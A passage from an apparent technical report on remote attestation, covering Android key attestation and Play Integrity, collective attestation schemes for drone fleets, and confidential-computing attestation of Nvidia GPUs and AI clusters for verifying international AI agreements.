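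The replacements may eventually be broken too. Otto reports that research Anthropic published earlier that week slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, but does not provide a practical attack. The joint statement describes the secret findings as unrelated to that work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had presented an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, which no production system used. A drone maker that has to build an algorithm permanently into its chips could require two different kinds of signature on every update, so that a forger would have to break both.

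R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that many of the NSA's "immediate" steps take months or years, and that some have to happen in order. For instance, new certificates need new certificate authorities first. Attestation also has its own deadline, the point at which the old algorithm fails. Until then, a drone with hardware that supports the change can create a post-quantum key and sign it with its old attestation key, which gives the manufacturer good reason to certify the new one. Afterward, anyone could forge that signature, so the manufacturer would have to examine each drone in person.

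## The record of attestation on phones

Android attestation has already had leaked keys, revocations and a change of root certificate. Android phones are also part of the largest deployment of attestation in which many owners have a reason to deceive the verifier. Some owners replace their phone's operating system or *root* the phone, which means taking full control of its software. A bank may refuse such a phone because the owner, or malware, could tamper with the bank's app.

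### What an Android phone signs

Apps can ask a protected part of the phone, either a TEE or a separate security chip, to create keys for them. In *key attestation*, this hardware also certifies the new key and describes the phone. Google has required phones to support it since Android 8.0. A-SIT Plus, a company that makes software for checking such evidence, sets out the steps, which for a bank would be:

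1. The bank's server sends its app a nonce.
2. The app passes the nonce to the secure hardware and requests a new key pair.
3. The hardware signs a certificate for the new public key with the phone's attestation key. The certificate contains the nonce, the app's identity and the phone's boot state.
4. The app sends this certificate to the bank, with the chain of certificates that links it to Google's root.
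5. The bank checks the signatures, the nonce and the contents, and looks up every certificate in Google's revocation list.

The boot state shows whether the phone checked its operating system's signature at start-up, and the certificate identifies the key used for that signature. A bank can therefore accept any operating system that a particular manufacturer has signed, without keeping a list of hashes. An aviation authority would need more specific evidence, because a drone maker could sign many systems that lack the certified checker.

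Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns companies not to check the evidence on the phone, since a compromised phone could approve its own evidence. The server also has to read the phone's details from the certificate nearest the root that contains them, because an attacker can add certificates with false details to the end of a genuine chain.

### From SafetyNet to Play Integrity

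Most companies that check Android phones leave the judgement to Google. Google's first service for this, SafetyNet attestation, began in March 2015 (Google, 2017). According to *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), Google's software on the phone ran several checks and sent the findings, with the company's nonce, to a Google server. The server returned a signed verdict to the company's app, which forwarded it to the company. In the IETF's terms, the phone was the attester, Google the verifier and the company the relying party.

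The early checks ran inside the operating system, so a modified system could falsify the results. *Vronicle* (2021) names Magisk, a rooting tool, as one tool owners used to bypass them. Google then added checks based on Arm's TrustZone, and Magisk could not bypass those.

Google introduced a successor, Play Integrity, in February 2022 and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025. The new service also reports whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes. It describes the phone with up to three labels. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the rules that have applied to those phones since May 2025:

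| Label | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | Key attestation on a physical device; the owner may have unlocked or modified the system |
| Device integrity | A locked bootloader and a manufacturer's operating system that Google has certified |
| Strong integrity | Device integrity, plus security updates from the last year |

A strong label has required a recent update only since May 2025. Google estimated that this new rule would remove about 14.5% of strong verdicts on these phones, while requiring hardware evidence for device integrity would affect only about 0.4% of verdicts. *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private* (Elliott, 2024), written by a Google product manager, advised companies to have a fallback for customers without the strong label. Microsoft delayed enforcing the new definition in Intune, its tool for managing employees' devices,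 until 30 September 2025.

The change made software tricks much less useful on newer phones. But attackers with a stolen attestation key could still pass.

Play Integrity also has a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Its original mode reassesses the phone for every request, but a faster mode, added in July 2023, reuses findings stored on the phone, so the phone may have changed since Google's software examined it.

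### Apple's App Attest

On an iPhone, the Secure Enclave creates a key that never leaves it. Apple certifies the key and names the app that requested it. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) explains that the company's server checks the result against Apple's certificates and keeps the public key, but in that design the server sends each Play Integrity token to Google for a verdict.

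App Attest covers less than Google's system. *I-HITL* (2026) points out that App Attest does not verify the integrity of the operating system, so the company has to assume that nobody has *jailbroken* the iPhone (the equivalent of rooting it). An aviation authority with this kind of evidence would know that a drone held a genuine copy of the checker, but not whether the drone's operating system could interfere with it.

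### What apps do with the evidence

A correct verdict protects a company only if its software uses the verdict properly. In *SafetyNOT*, Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi (2021) examined 163,773 popular apps and found 62 that tried to use SafetyNet. None used it entirely correctly, and more than half checked the result on the phone, where an attacker could alter the check. Some apps continued as normal after an error, which an attacker can cause, and some ran the check only when first opened. Of the 62 apps, 21 changed their behaviour when they detected tampering, and the researchers prevented this in 16 of those.

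A newer study suggests that attestation is still uncommon. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, searched 125,421 apps that they had collected in April 2025, three months after SafetyNet shut down:

| Type of app | Apps | Used neither service | SafetyNet only, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million downloads | 69,312 | 86.7% | 30.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 75.8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 77.3% |
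| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 78.3% |

Some of these apps may be abandoned. The search also could not show what a company's server does with a verdict, so the share of apps that enforce one is probably smaller than the table suggests. Most references to Play Integrity were in third-party code, such as Google's Firebase and reCAPTCHA, and the app's developer may not have planned to use attestation.

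MacDonald and Herwig infer that the banking apps with only SafetyNet either never depended on it or fail open, so customers kept their access when Google turned the service off. A drone that failed open in the same situation would have kept flying without any check, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

Elliott reports that apps with Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This is weak evidence that attestation itself causes the difference. MacDonald and Herwig found that most apps that call Play Integrity also use other defences, and companies that take fraud seriously are more likely to adopt all of them.

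### Leaked manufacturer keys

Google supplied attestation keys to manufacturers and required them to install one on every phone with Android 8.0 or later (Google 2019). It used the same key for a large batch of phones to prevent tracking.

A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how some of these keys escaped. Manufacturers received them in files called *keyboxes*. A properly made keybox is encrypted for one phone's hardware and useless anywhere else. But test software also accepted unencrypted keyboxes, and some manufacturers or suppliers used these in phones they sold, against Google's rules. Anyone who copied such a file could make an altered phone produce evidence that appeared to come from an intact one, without breaking the cryptography or the secure hardware.

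Google revokes leaked keys by adding their certificates to a public list. It finds leaked keys by analysing attestation evidence, searching social media and taking reports from researchers. Revoking a key shared by a batch of phones also makes every intact phone in that batch fail attestation. Under its policy, Google typically revokes a leaked key within several days of finding it, but it considers how many phones would be affected and usually delays if those phones can securely receive new keys.

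Keys can circulate for some time before Google finds them. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys on sale often last a few days to a couple of weeks once many people use them. Licel, a security company, claims in *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) that it spots maliciously used keys two months earlier on average. It also says that criminals use these keys to defeat online identity checks. Licel sells this information to banks and similar firms, so it has reason to stress the danger.

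A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor tool for mass fraud, because criminals would need a constant supply of new ones and phishing is cheaper. It thinks the keys are more useful to someone who controls the phone and wants to get past a check, which is also the position of a drone's owner.

### Remote key provisioning

Google's main response to the leaks was *remote key provisioning*, which *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes. Each phone generates a permanent key pair in its secure hardware, and the factory sends only the public half to Google. When the owner connects the phone to the internet, the phone creates new attestation keys and uses its permanent key to sign a request for certificates. Google checks the request and issues certificates that last up to about two months.

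The factory never handles a private key, so it can't leak one. Google can revoke a single phone's keys and refuse new certificates to phones with software it knows is compromised. Each app receives a different attestation key, which prevents companies from matching their records. Google divides the work between its servers so that the server that recognises the phone doesn't see the new keys.

Bires expected the scheme to be compulsory from Android 13, but only phones that launch with Android 16 or later have to do without factory keys. Google states that key leaks affect only the older method. That is fair for leaks from factories, but an attacker who broke into a phone's secure hardware could presumably use its permanent key to request certificates for as long as Google didn't notice.

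The new root certificate had less effect on security. It began signing in February 2026, and phones with remote provisioning were due to use it exclusively from 10 April. Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change* warned that verifiers trusting only the old root would then reject most modern phones. Phones with factory keys can't switch, so companies that serve them have to trust both roots and remain exposed to leaked factory keys. A company that trusted only the new root would in effect require remote provisioning, and would lose every customer with an older phone. The new root uses an elliptic-curve key, and Google plans a post-quantum one based on ML-DSA.

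An authority starting a new drone fleet could avoid this problem by refusing factory-installed keys from the first day.

### GrapheneOS and unpatched phones

GrapheneOS is a version of Android hardened against attack. Its users can relock the bootloader after installing it, so the phone's hardware checks the system at every start. A phone running GrapheneOS still can't get the device integrity label, because Google has not certified the system. A certified phone that has missed years of security updates can get that label, since only strong integrity requires a recent update, and only on Android 13 or later.

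Attestation can shut people out of more than banking. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that Volkswagen's app stopped letting GrapheneOS users control their cars. In 2025, users had complained that the European Union's digital identity wallet also required attestation.

In its *Attestation compatibility guide*, GrapheneOS asks companies to use key attestation directly and add the project's signing keys to their lists of approved systems. Companies could then check a phone's patch level themselves and wouldn't depend on Google's servers for each verdict. GrapheneOS also recommends *pinning*, in which a company records a key from a particular phone's hardware and checks that later evidence comes from the same phone, so that a key leaked from another phone can't be used to impersonate it.

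Google replies that Play Integrity blocks nobody, because companies decide how to act on its verdicts. It also notes that any developer can use key attestation directly, and that certified phones have passed hundreds of compatibility tests. These points are accurate, but they leave out that companies receive the device integrity label by default and must opt in to see basic integrity. A company that relies on the default label therefore turns GrapheneOS away, perhaps without having considered it.

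The developers' claim to better security is harder to judge. *The Clone Strikes Back* (2026), a study of 14 Android-based systems, confirmed that GrapheneOS was missing 15 patches. That casts some doubt on the claim but doesn't show that the system is less secure than an old certified phone. The technical objection to Play Integrity doesn't depend on GrapheneOS being perfect, because the label records Google's approval, not the phone's security.

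Another approval list would not end the dispute. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 GrapheneOS called for a boycott of Unified Attestation, a European alternative, because phone makers would control its list. Rudra's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives* (2026) reports that by November the project wanted to talk to the US Justice Department and expected Google to start locking the bootloaders of its Pixel phones.

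The same question about who controls the list would arise for enforcement devices. If a large drone maker ran the testing institute, it could refuse to approve a rival's better checker. The authority should publish its criteria and let any manufacturer apply. Treaty partners would want a joint body to keep the list.

### What a bank can tolerate

Banks can live with imperfect attestation because it is one defence among several. Suppose that a bank has a million customers, that 0.1% of their phones pass when they should fail, and that each of those phones costs the bank $200 a year. These are illustrative figures:

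> 1,000,000 × 0.001 × $200 = $200,000

A large bank can absorb that loss. It can also limit transfers from suspect phones, ask for a second proof of identity and reverse some payments.

The same failure rate among 10,000 drones leaves ten that can fly anywhere. Their owners would probably be the people who most want to break the rule, since defeating attestation takes effort. If one of these drones flies into an airliner, the authority can't undo the damage. An AI company could do even more with a few false identities if each represented a whole server. A bank can also let a customer whose phone fails attestation log in another way, but a drone that fails would be grounded until it was inspected.

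Banks also benefit because sellers advertise leaked keys and many buyers use the same one, which gives Google a chance to notice. The authority has no such chance when a drone's owner keeps a stolen key private.

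## Attesting large fleets of small devices

Suppose that the aviation authority has a million drone controllers to check and wants new evidence from each of them every hour. The testing institute then receives

> 1,000,000 reports / 3,600 seconds ≈ 278 reports per second

An ordinary server can check a million signatures an hour. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 0.1% of honest controllers fail attestation each round because of lost messages or botched updates, the institute flags 1,000 honest drones every hour. If the drones of ten cheating owners also fail, they make up only about 1% of those flagged.

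The institute can ask the flagged drones to attest again. If the failures were independent, only about one honest drone would fail twice. But a damaged radio or a half-installed update will probably cause a second failure too, and a cheat can restore the approved software before the second request. A protected record of the last change to program memory, such as RATA's, would still expose the cheat.

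Research on *collective attestation*, also called swarm attestation, mostly concerns devices that can't reach a server directly. A sensor in a factory may have only enough radio power to reach its neighbours, so other devices have to relay its report, which drains their batteries. Collective schemes combine the reports on the way.

### How SEDA counts a swarm

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, presented the first such scheme. The operator gives each device a signing key and a certificate for the hash of its approved software. When a device joins, it swaps certificates with each neighbour, stores the neighbour's approved hash and agrees on a shared key. An attestation then runs as follows:

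1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, the *initiator*.
2. The initiator sends a new session number to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each device treats the first sender as its parent, so the links form a *spanning tree*, a branching network that reaches every device without loops.
3. Each device measures its software and sends its parent a message authentication code over the hash. The parent checks the code against the hash it stored.
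4. Each device also sends its parent two totals for the devices below it: how many passed and how many answered.
5. The initiator signs the final totals and its own measurement, and sends them to the verifier.

In a fleet of 1,000, the initiator should report that 999 of 999 other devices passed. A result of 998 out of 999 means that one failed, while 949 out of 949 means that 50 are missing. SEDA leaves devices that don't respond out of both totals. The session number prevents double counting by keeping a device from joining the tree under a second parent.

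The tree saves time because devices on the same level work in parallel. If every device has four children, ten levels below the initiator hold about 1.4 million devices. Charts in *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation*, the accompanying technical report, show simulated trees of a million devices finishing in less than 25 seconds on 8 MHz SMART chips and less than 1.6 seconds on 24 MHz TrustLite chips. The SMART figure can't include the initiator's signature, which the researchers estimate would take 56.9 seconds alone.

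Other layouts are much slower. The simulation used a delay of 20 milliseconds per link, so a request would take more than five hours just to reach the end of a chain of a million devices.

### What a single total costs the enforcer

SEDA's verifier accepts the swarm only if every device passes. With a false failure rate of 0.1%, a fleet of 1,000 honest devices would pass about 37% of the time:

> 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

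A fleet of a million devices would almost never pass as a whole. Totals are more informative than a yes or no, but if the authority learns only that two drones failed, it doesn't know which ones to ground.

Asokan and colleagues suggest that each parent add the identifiers of failed children to its report. They recommend this for small swarms or fleets with few failures, because each identifier makes the report longer. At eight bytes each, 1,000 identifiers take up 8 kilobytes, twice the working memory of a microcontroller with 4 kilobytes, and the devices near the top of the tree have to pass on the whole list.

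In a four-way tree of a million devices, each child of the initiator carries the reports of about 250,000. SEDA keeps its code and keys in protected memory, so malware on one of these children can't forge the totals, but it can drop messages. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) says earlier schemes don't adequately address this weakness. A cheat could silence a whole branch to make one drone's absence look like a network fault.

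An owner who extracts a device's keys can forge results for that device and all its descendants. Asokan and colleagues propose that a device's parent and grandparent should both check it, which protects against the theft of one device's keys but not those of two neighbouring devices. A delivery company's drones mostly neighbour one another, so this is weak protection against the company itself.

Sampling would reduce the traffic. For a fleet of about 100,000, Asokan and colleagues calculate that attesting 9% gives a result accurate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. That is accurate enough to estimate how many drones have an update, but one percentage point of the fleet is 1,000 drones. If ten drones were altered, a 9% sample would have a 61% chance of including at least one of them. Hourly samples would give each drone about a 90% chance of being selected at least once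 a day, provided nobody could predict the selection.

### SANA: signatures that outsiders can check

Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2016), in *SANA*, removed the need to trust the relays. Each device signs its own result, and any router or cloud server can combine the signatures. Write *xᵢ* for the private key of device *i*, *M* for a message that includes the approved software and the nonce, and H(*M*) for a point on an elliptic curve that anyone can compute from *M*. The device's signature is H(*M*) raised to the power *xᵢ*. A relay multiplies the signatures together:

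> H(*M*)^*x₁* × H(*M*)^*x₂* × … × H(*M*)^*xₙ* = H(*M*)^(*x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*)

The verifier multiplies the devices' public keys in the same way. It can then check the combined signature with a *pairing*, a function that lets it compare the hidden exponents without revealing them. If every device signed *M*, two pairings are enough for any number of devices.

A device running unapproved software signs its own measurement instead of *M*. The relay keeps that device's public key and measurement in the report, so the verifier learns which device failed and what it was running. Each failed device adds 32 bytes, and each different unapproved version adds 20.

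SANA also handles mixed versions. The fleet's owner signs a list of approved versions, and a device running any of them signs the same *M*. The report stays short, but the authority can't see how many drones still run a version it plans to withdraw. It could find out by leaving that version off the list for one round, since every drone running it would then appear by name in the report.

With SANA, an attacker who extracts one device's key can lie only about that device. A dishonest relay can still drop messages. If even one device is missing, the combined signature doesn't match the combined public key, so the verifier has to know whose keys to leave out. Ambrosin and colleagues acknowledge that harmless errors can make verification fail.

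In simulation, SANA attested a million devices in 2.5 seconds. Creating one signature takes about 2.2 seconds on a TyTAN chip, which is too long if the chip is also keeping a drone level.

### DARPA: noticing that a device has gone missing

SEDA and SANA both rely on hardware that keeps a device's own keys secret. *DARPA: Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) tries to detect the theft of those keys. It assumes that an attacker has to switch a device off or remove it for some minimum time to open the chip.

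Every device therefore broadcasts a signed *heartbeat* at regular intervals, and all the others record who was present. Write *h* for the interval, *δ* for the largest difference between two devices' clocks and *d* for the longest network delay. The longest absence that can go unnoticed is

> *h* + 2*δ* + *d*

If the interval between heartbeats is shorter than the time an attack takes, every device that stays in place will fail to receive at least one heartbeat from a captured device. Even if the attacker captures all the devices but one, the remaining device will still have this evidence. At the next attestation, each device reports one bit indicating whether it detected any absence. Relays combine these bits into a report of constant size, from which the verifier can learn that some device was absent but not which one.

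Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in their own design. While an attacker took one device apart, malware could turn back the clocks on the other devices, which would then accept that device's late heartbeats. Each device therefore needs a clock that software can't change.

A heartbeat round took about 13 seconds in a simulated network of 1,000 devices, and the time grew in proportion to the number of devices. At that rate, a round for a million devices would take 3.6 hours, while the researchers estimate that the shortest attacks that involve opening a chip take several hours. They exclude attacks that read secrets from a device while it keeps running.

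The heartbeat method could suit factory machines that are never switched off. Drones run out of battery, spend nights in sheds and fly out of range, so the system would report false captures all day. Ibrahim and colleagues accept these false alarms to avoid missing a real capture, but an authority with a million drones could not investigate them all.

### LISA and SCRAPS

LISA, from 2017, is a pair of lighter protocols in which devices check one another's reports before forwarding them, to stop replays. Its designers also proposed a measure called *Quality of Swarm Attestation*. *ERASMUS* (2017) explains that this ranges from a yes or no for the whole swarm to the state of every device and a map of their connections. SEDA's totals fall in between. An enforcement authority needs reports close to the most detailed end of the range because it has to act against particular devices.

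SCRAPS, from 2022, moves the checking to a *smart contract*, a program that many computers run together on a blockchain. Each device sends its evidence to the contract, which checks the device once. Any number of verifiers can collect the evidence later without trusting the contract. This would suit treaty partners who all want to see the same results, and nobody has to be online at the same time as the device. Producing a report is slow on small chips, however. According to Frolikov and colleagues, it took 2.1 seconds on a 150 MHz processor and 40 seconds on a 20 MHz one.

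### Measuring every device at the same moment

A request takes time to spread through a tree, so devices measure themselves at different times. Suppose that drone A passes at 10:00:00, malware infects it at 10:00:05, and drone B passes at 10:00:10. The institute concludes that both are clean, even though A is now infected. A single device has the same gap between check and use, but in a fleet, malware could exploit it by moving between devices.

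Frolikov and colleagues built a system called TRAIN to narrow the gap. If the devices have synchronised clocks, the request simply states when to measure. Otherwise, it contains the height of the tree, *L*, and a counter *l* that each device increases by one before passing the request on. A device then waits for

> (*L* − *l*) × (time to send a request + time to check it)

Devices near the verifier wait longest and those at the bottom don't wait, so they all start at about the same time. In the researchers' example, a request takes 10 seconds to travel down 10,000 levels, and clock drift leaves a gap of about one millisecond between start times. This assumes equal delays on every link, which a congested radio network won't provide.

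Each device checks the request with a *hash chain*. The verifier hashes a secret many times in a row and gives the devices the last value. With each request it reveals the preceding value in the chain, which a device confirms by hashing it once and comparing the result with the value it already holds. A drone that missed three requests catches up by hashing the next value it receives four times.

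TRAIN took 13.0 milliseconds to check a request on an 8 MHz chip and 29.5 to produce the report. It is this fast because it builds on either RATA or CASU, which don't need to read the whole program again. CASU blocks every change to program memory except an authorised update. TRAIN adds at most 11 look-up tables and 14 registers to either design. Trusted code also controls the network connection, so malware on a relay can't discard attestation messages. A controller that adjusts its motors 1,500 times a second would still miss about 44 adjustments while producing the report, and every drone in the fleet would miss them at the same time.

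In TRAIN, each device protects its report with its own key, the reports are not combined, and the verifier sorts devices into three lists: passed, failed and silent. An enforcer needs these lists, but sending every report separately brings back the traffic that SEDA avoided. Each report contains a 32-byte hash and an authentication code, which is also 32 bytes if sent in full. Sending a million reports over one link at the simulation's speed of 250 kilobits per second would take at least 34 minutes. Frolikov and colleagues report run times that grow only with the height of the tree, so their simulation seems to leave out the time reports spend waiting for the link.

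### Simulations, test beds and real fleets

The large numbers in this field come from simulations, in which researchers time the cryptography on a chip and let a program imitate the network:

| Scheme | Physical basis | Simulated devices |
|---|---|---|
| SEDA | Two research designs, neither available as a manufactured chip | Up to 1,000,000 |
| SANA | Signatures timed on TyTAN and a cloud server | Up to 1,000,000 |
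| DARPA | Delays measured on TyTAN | 1,000 for the 13-second heartbeat round |
| TRAIN | Three reprogrammable boards wired to a laptop | Up to 1,000,000 |
| ESAU | Delays measured on a Raspberry Pi 4 | 100,000 |

*ESAU* (2026), which like SCRAPS uses an untrusted go-between, reports attesting 100,000 devices in 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the shape of the tree. These results show that the computation scales, but they don't include the interference, flat batteries and failed updates that cause false alarms in practice. The papers on SEDA, SANA and TRAIN report no trial on a working fleet. Android phones are a working fleet, but each phone reports to a server individually.

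### Drones that move and run different versions

Most collective schemes require the network to stay unchanged during a run. *PADS* (2018) points out that SEDA and SANA require every device to stay connected throughout. TRAIN has the same requirement. Two drones flying past each other in opposite directions, each at 20 metres per second and with a radio range of 200 metres, are in contact for only 10 seconds. SALAD, designed for fast-changing networks, spreads the results among all the devices, but *slimIoT* (2018) notes that this scales poorly when devices have little memory to store a fleet-wide report.

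A drone can instead measure itself on a schedule, keep the results and deliver them when it is next in contact, as *ERASMUS* proposes. The authority would learn about a violation late, but it wouldn't need a connected network. If the drones have mobile internet, they can report individually whenever they have a signal, so there is little reason to build a tree.

Combining results makes more sense inside a single drone. Its motor controllers stay in fixed positions, and the authority only needs to know whether all of them pass. The main controller could check them and include the result in its own evidence. An AI cluster has a similarly stable layout.

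Software updates are another source of false alarms. In SEDA, an updated device sends its new certificate to its neighbours, and any neighbour that misses the message will fail the device at the next check. If 2% of a million drones haven't updated when the authority withdraws the old version, 20,000 fail at once. The institute should therefore record each drone's version and sort the drones into at least four groups: current, old but allowed until a stated date, withdrawn, and unknown. Inspectors should check drones with unknown hashes before those running withdrawn versions, which are usually the result of a careless owner. The certificates also need expiry dates, or a drone could return to a flawed version and show its old certificate to new neighbours.

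### What to infer from silence

Asokan and colleagues count a silent device as compromised, on the grounds that it isn't working correctly either way. That is reasonable for a factory, where someone can go and look. For drones, suppose that one in 10,000 has been altered and never answers, and that 2% of honest drones are silent in any given hour. These are illustrative figures. Among a million drones, the institute hears nothing from 100 altered ones and 19,998 honest ones, so the probability that a silent drone has been altered is

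> 100 / (100 + 19,998) ≈ 0.5%

An hour without contact from a drone is a good reason not to renew its permission to fly, even though the silence is poor grounds for accusing anyone. If the drone needs a current token to start its motors, it then stays on the ground until it reconnects and passes attestation.

An owner who has bypassed the token can still fly, so the authority needs a second source of information, such as radar or reports from airports. A drone that has stopped attesting may just be in storage, but one that is in the air after its last token expired has probably lost contact in flight or had its controls bypassed. The longer it flies, the less likely it is that it has only lost contact.

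The institute should also look at which drones go silent together. If a whole district disappears at once, the likely cause is a failed radio mast, and the institute can repeat its attestation request by another route. Once the mast is working again, the institute can see which drones are still missing. Drones that reconnect should have an unbroken record for the silent period, and the institute should first inspect any that restarted or changed their software during it.

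## Attesting AI accelerators and clusters

An AI cluster stays in one place and its chips are nearly always connected, so an inspectorate could usually tell why a chip had stopped responding. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. Most public evidence on attesting *accelerators*, the chips that do AI's heavy arithmetic, concerns Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which have had built-in attestation since the H100.

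### How an Nvidia GPU attests

Nvidia has published little about how its system works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100 from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's software, and intercepted messages between that software and the chip.

Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. At start-up, the GPU mixes a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, much as DICE does, and certifies that key with the identity key. The GPU can't work in this mode alone. It needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and a program in that virtual machine does the checking:

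1. It collects five certificates, which link the attestation key to Nvidia's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't supply a false one.
2. It asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
3. It requests the GPU's report and checks the signature. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or configuration.
4. It downloads Nvidia's signed reference values and compares them with the hashes.
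5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and give it work.

The GPU and the virtual machine also use SPDM, the protocol for components in one machine, to agree on session keys, and they encrypt the data they exchange. Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and decides on revocation. An American regulator might accept this, but a rival state would have to trust an American company at every step.

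Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks by scanning the control registers that the host computer can read. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values, and Nvidia has not published what they mean. Management commands to the GPU were encrypted, but the bookkeeping data around them was not, so a hostile host could alter that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. A company under inspection controls the host and would have plenty of time to look for ways to exploit this.

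### What the GPU's report leaves out

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes tests by the security company CENSUS of H100s with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. The GPU's attestation report covered its firmware and *fuses*, which hold permanent settings. It didn't cover the driver, which runs on the main processor and controls the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the agreement on session keys, so the virtual machine's own measurements have to cover the driver. The report also didn't show whether the GPU was in its "ready" state.

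Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked their evidence manually. The virtual machine put a hash of its TLS certificate in its TDX evidence, and the client fetched the GPU's result over a connection protected by that certificate. The virtual machine chose the GPU's nonce, so the client had to trust it to request new GPU evidence. TEE.fail exploited a similar dependence by using forged virtual-machine evidence to present another computer's GPU as the virtual machine's own.

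Even complete evidence about the firmware and driver can be the same for a GPU in a forbidden training run as for one running a permitted chatbot, so an inspectorate would also need a log from the virtual machine. *Part II* of a three-part study of flexHEG (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are developing such logs. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the initial software, and a session key signs the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm what ran, but the company being inspected could also run other software without logging it. To detect this, the inspectorate would have to compare the logged hours with the hours that all the GPUs were available.

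### From one GPU to a cluster

Frontier training uses many thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 did not protect its own memory or NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, so several H100s could exchange data securely only through the host. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both memory and NVLink.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost on a server with eight Blackwell B200s:

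| Work | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

These figures are for well-configured software, and poor settings raised the loss to between 30% and 40%. Confidential mode hardly affected the GPUs' arithmetic. Training lost more because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data. Limits on training would therefore apply to the work that confidential mode slows most. At a 10% loss, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose the work of 10,000. Encrypting traffic between servers, which the tests did not cover, would probably increase the loss.

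Attestation itself is quick. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds for a TDX virtual machine with one H200 GPU and the verifier on the same host. Attesting 100,000 such machines one at a time would take 32 hours, but servers can attest in parallel. Setting up the virtual machine took CENSUS about 20 minutes, which would matter more than attestation time when a cluster restarts.

An inspectorate must also know which chips are connected, or a company could attest 1,000 GPUs and quietly link them to 10,000 others. Petrie and Aarne propose that trusted hardware beside each accelerator control the connections:

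1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each device looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, either from a governing body or in a local table.
3. It creates a session key, encrypts it with each partner's public key and sends it to them.
4. Each partner checks that the sender is on its list and uses the session key to decrypt the data.

An undeclared GPU could then intercept the traffic but not read it. Each device uses one session key for all its partners, because training often sends the same data to many chips. Someone who breaks into one device could therefore impersonate every device that sends data to it. Having each sender occasionally sign with its private key would limit this.

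Some network switches add up results from many GPUs as the data passes through. They have to decrypt the data to do this, so they need the same protection and attestation as the accelerators.

The GPUs in a cluster also change as broken ones are replaced. If 1% of GPUs failed each year (an illustrative figure), a cluster of 100,000 would replace almost three a day, and the inspectorate would have to register a new identity key for each replacement. Inspectors would also need to account for the GPUs removed, since a company could report working ones as broken and move them to a secret site.

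Firmware updates are another routine change. Nvidia ships some GPU firmware with its driver, so a driver update can change the measurements. A large cluster will probably run two versions during the update. A firmware change can also change the attestation key, so the register should list the permanent identity keys.

### Open roots of trust

Outsiders can't inspect most of the hardware and firmware that start an H100 securely. Two open alternatives, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are published designs for small security processors that guard keys, check and measure firmware, and sign evidence. OpenTitan can be a separate chip, while Caliptra is a block that designers build into a larger chip, such as an accelerator. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that flexHEG's designers recommend both as a basis for their own processor.

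If the design is open, rival states can all search it for back doors, but they still have to establish that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips. They also suggest having three processors from different manufacturers vote on each decision, so that one dishonest manufacturer can't decide the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem.

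### flexHEG's processor and enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small open-source computer that checks how the accelerator is used. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through an *interlock* that the guarantee processor controls, so the processor can observe the work, encrypt what leaves the enclosure and stop the accelerator if the work breaks a rule.

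The interlock has to keep up with the accelerator. An H100 exchanges about 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Petrie and Aarne assume that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, so encrypting all the NVLink traffic would need

> 900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

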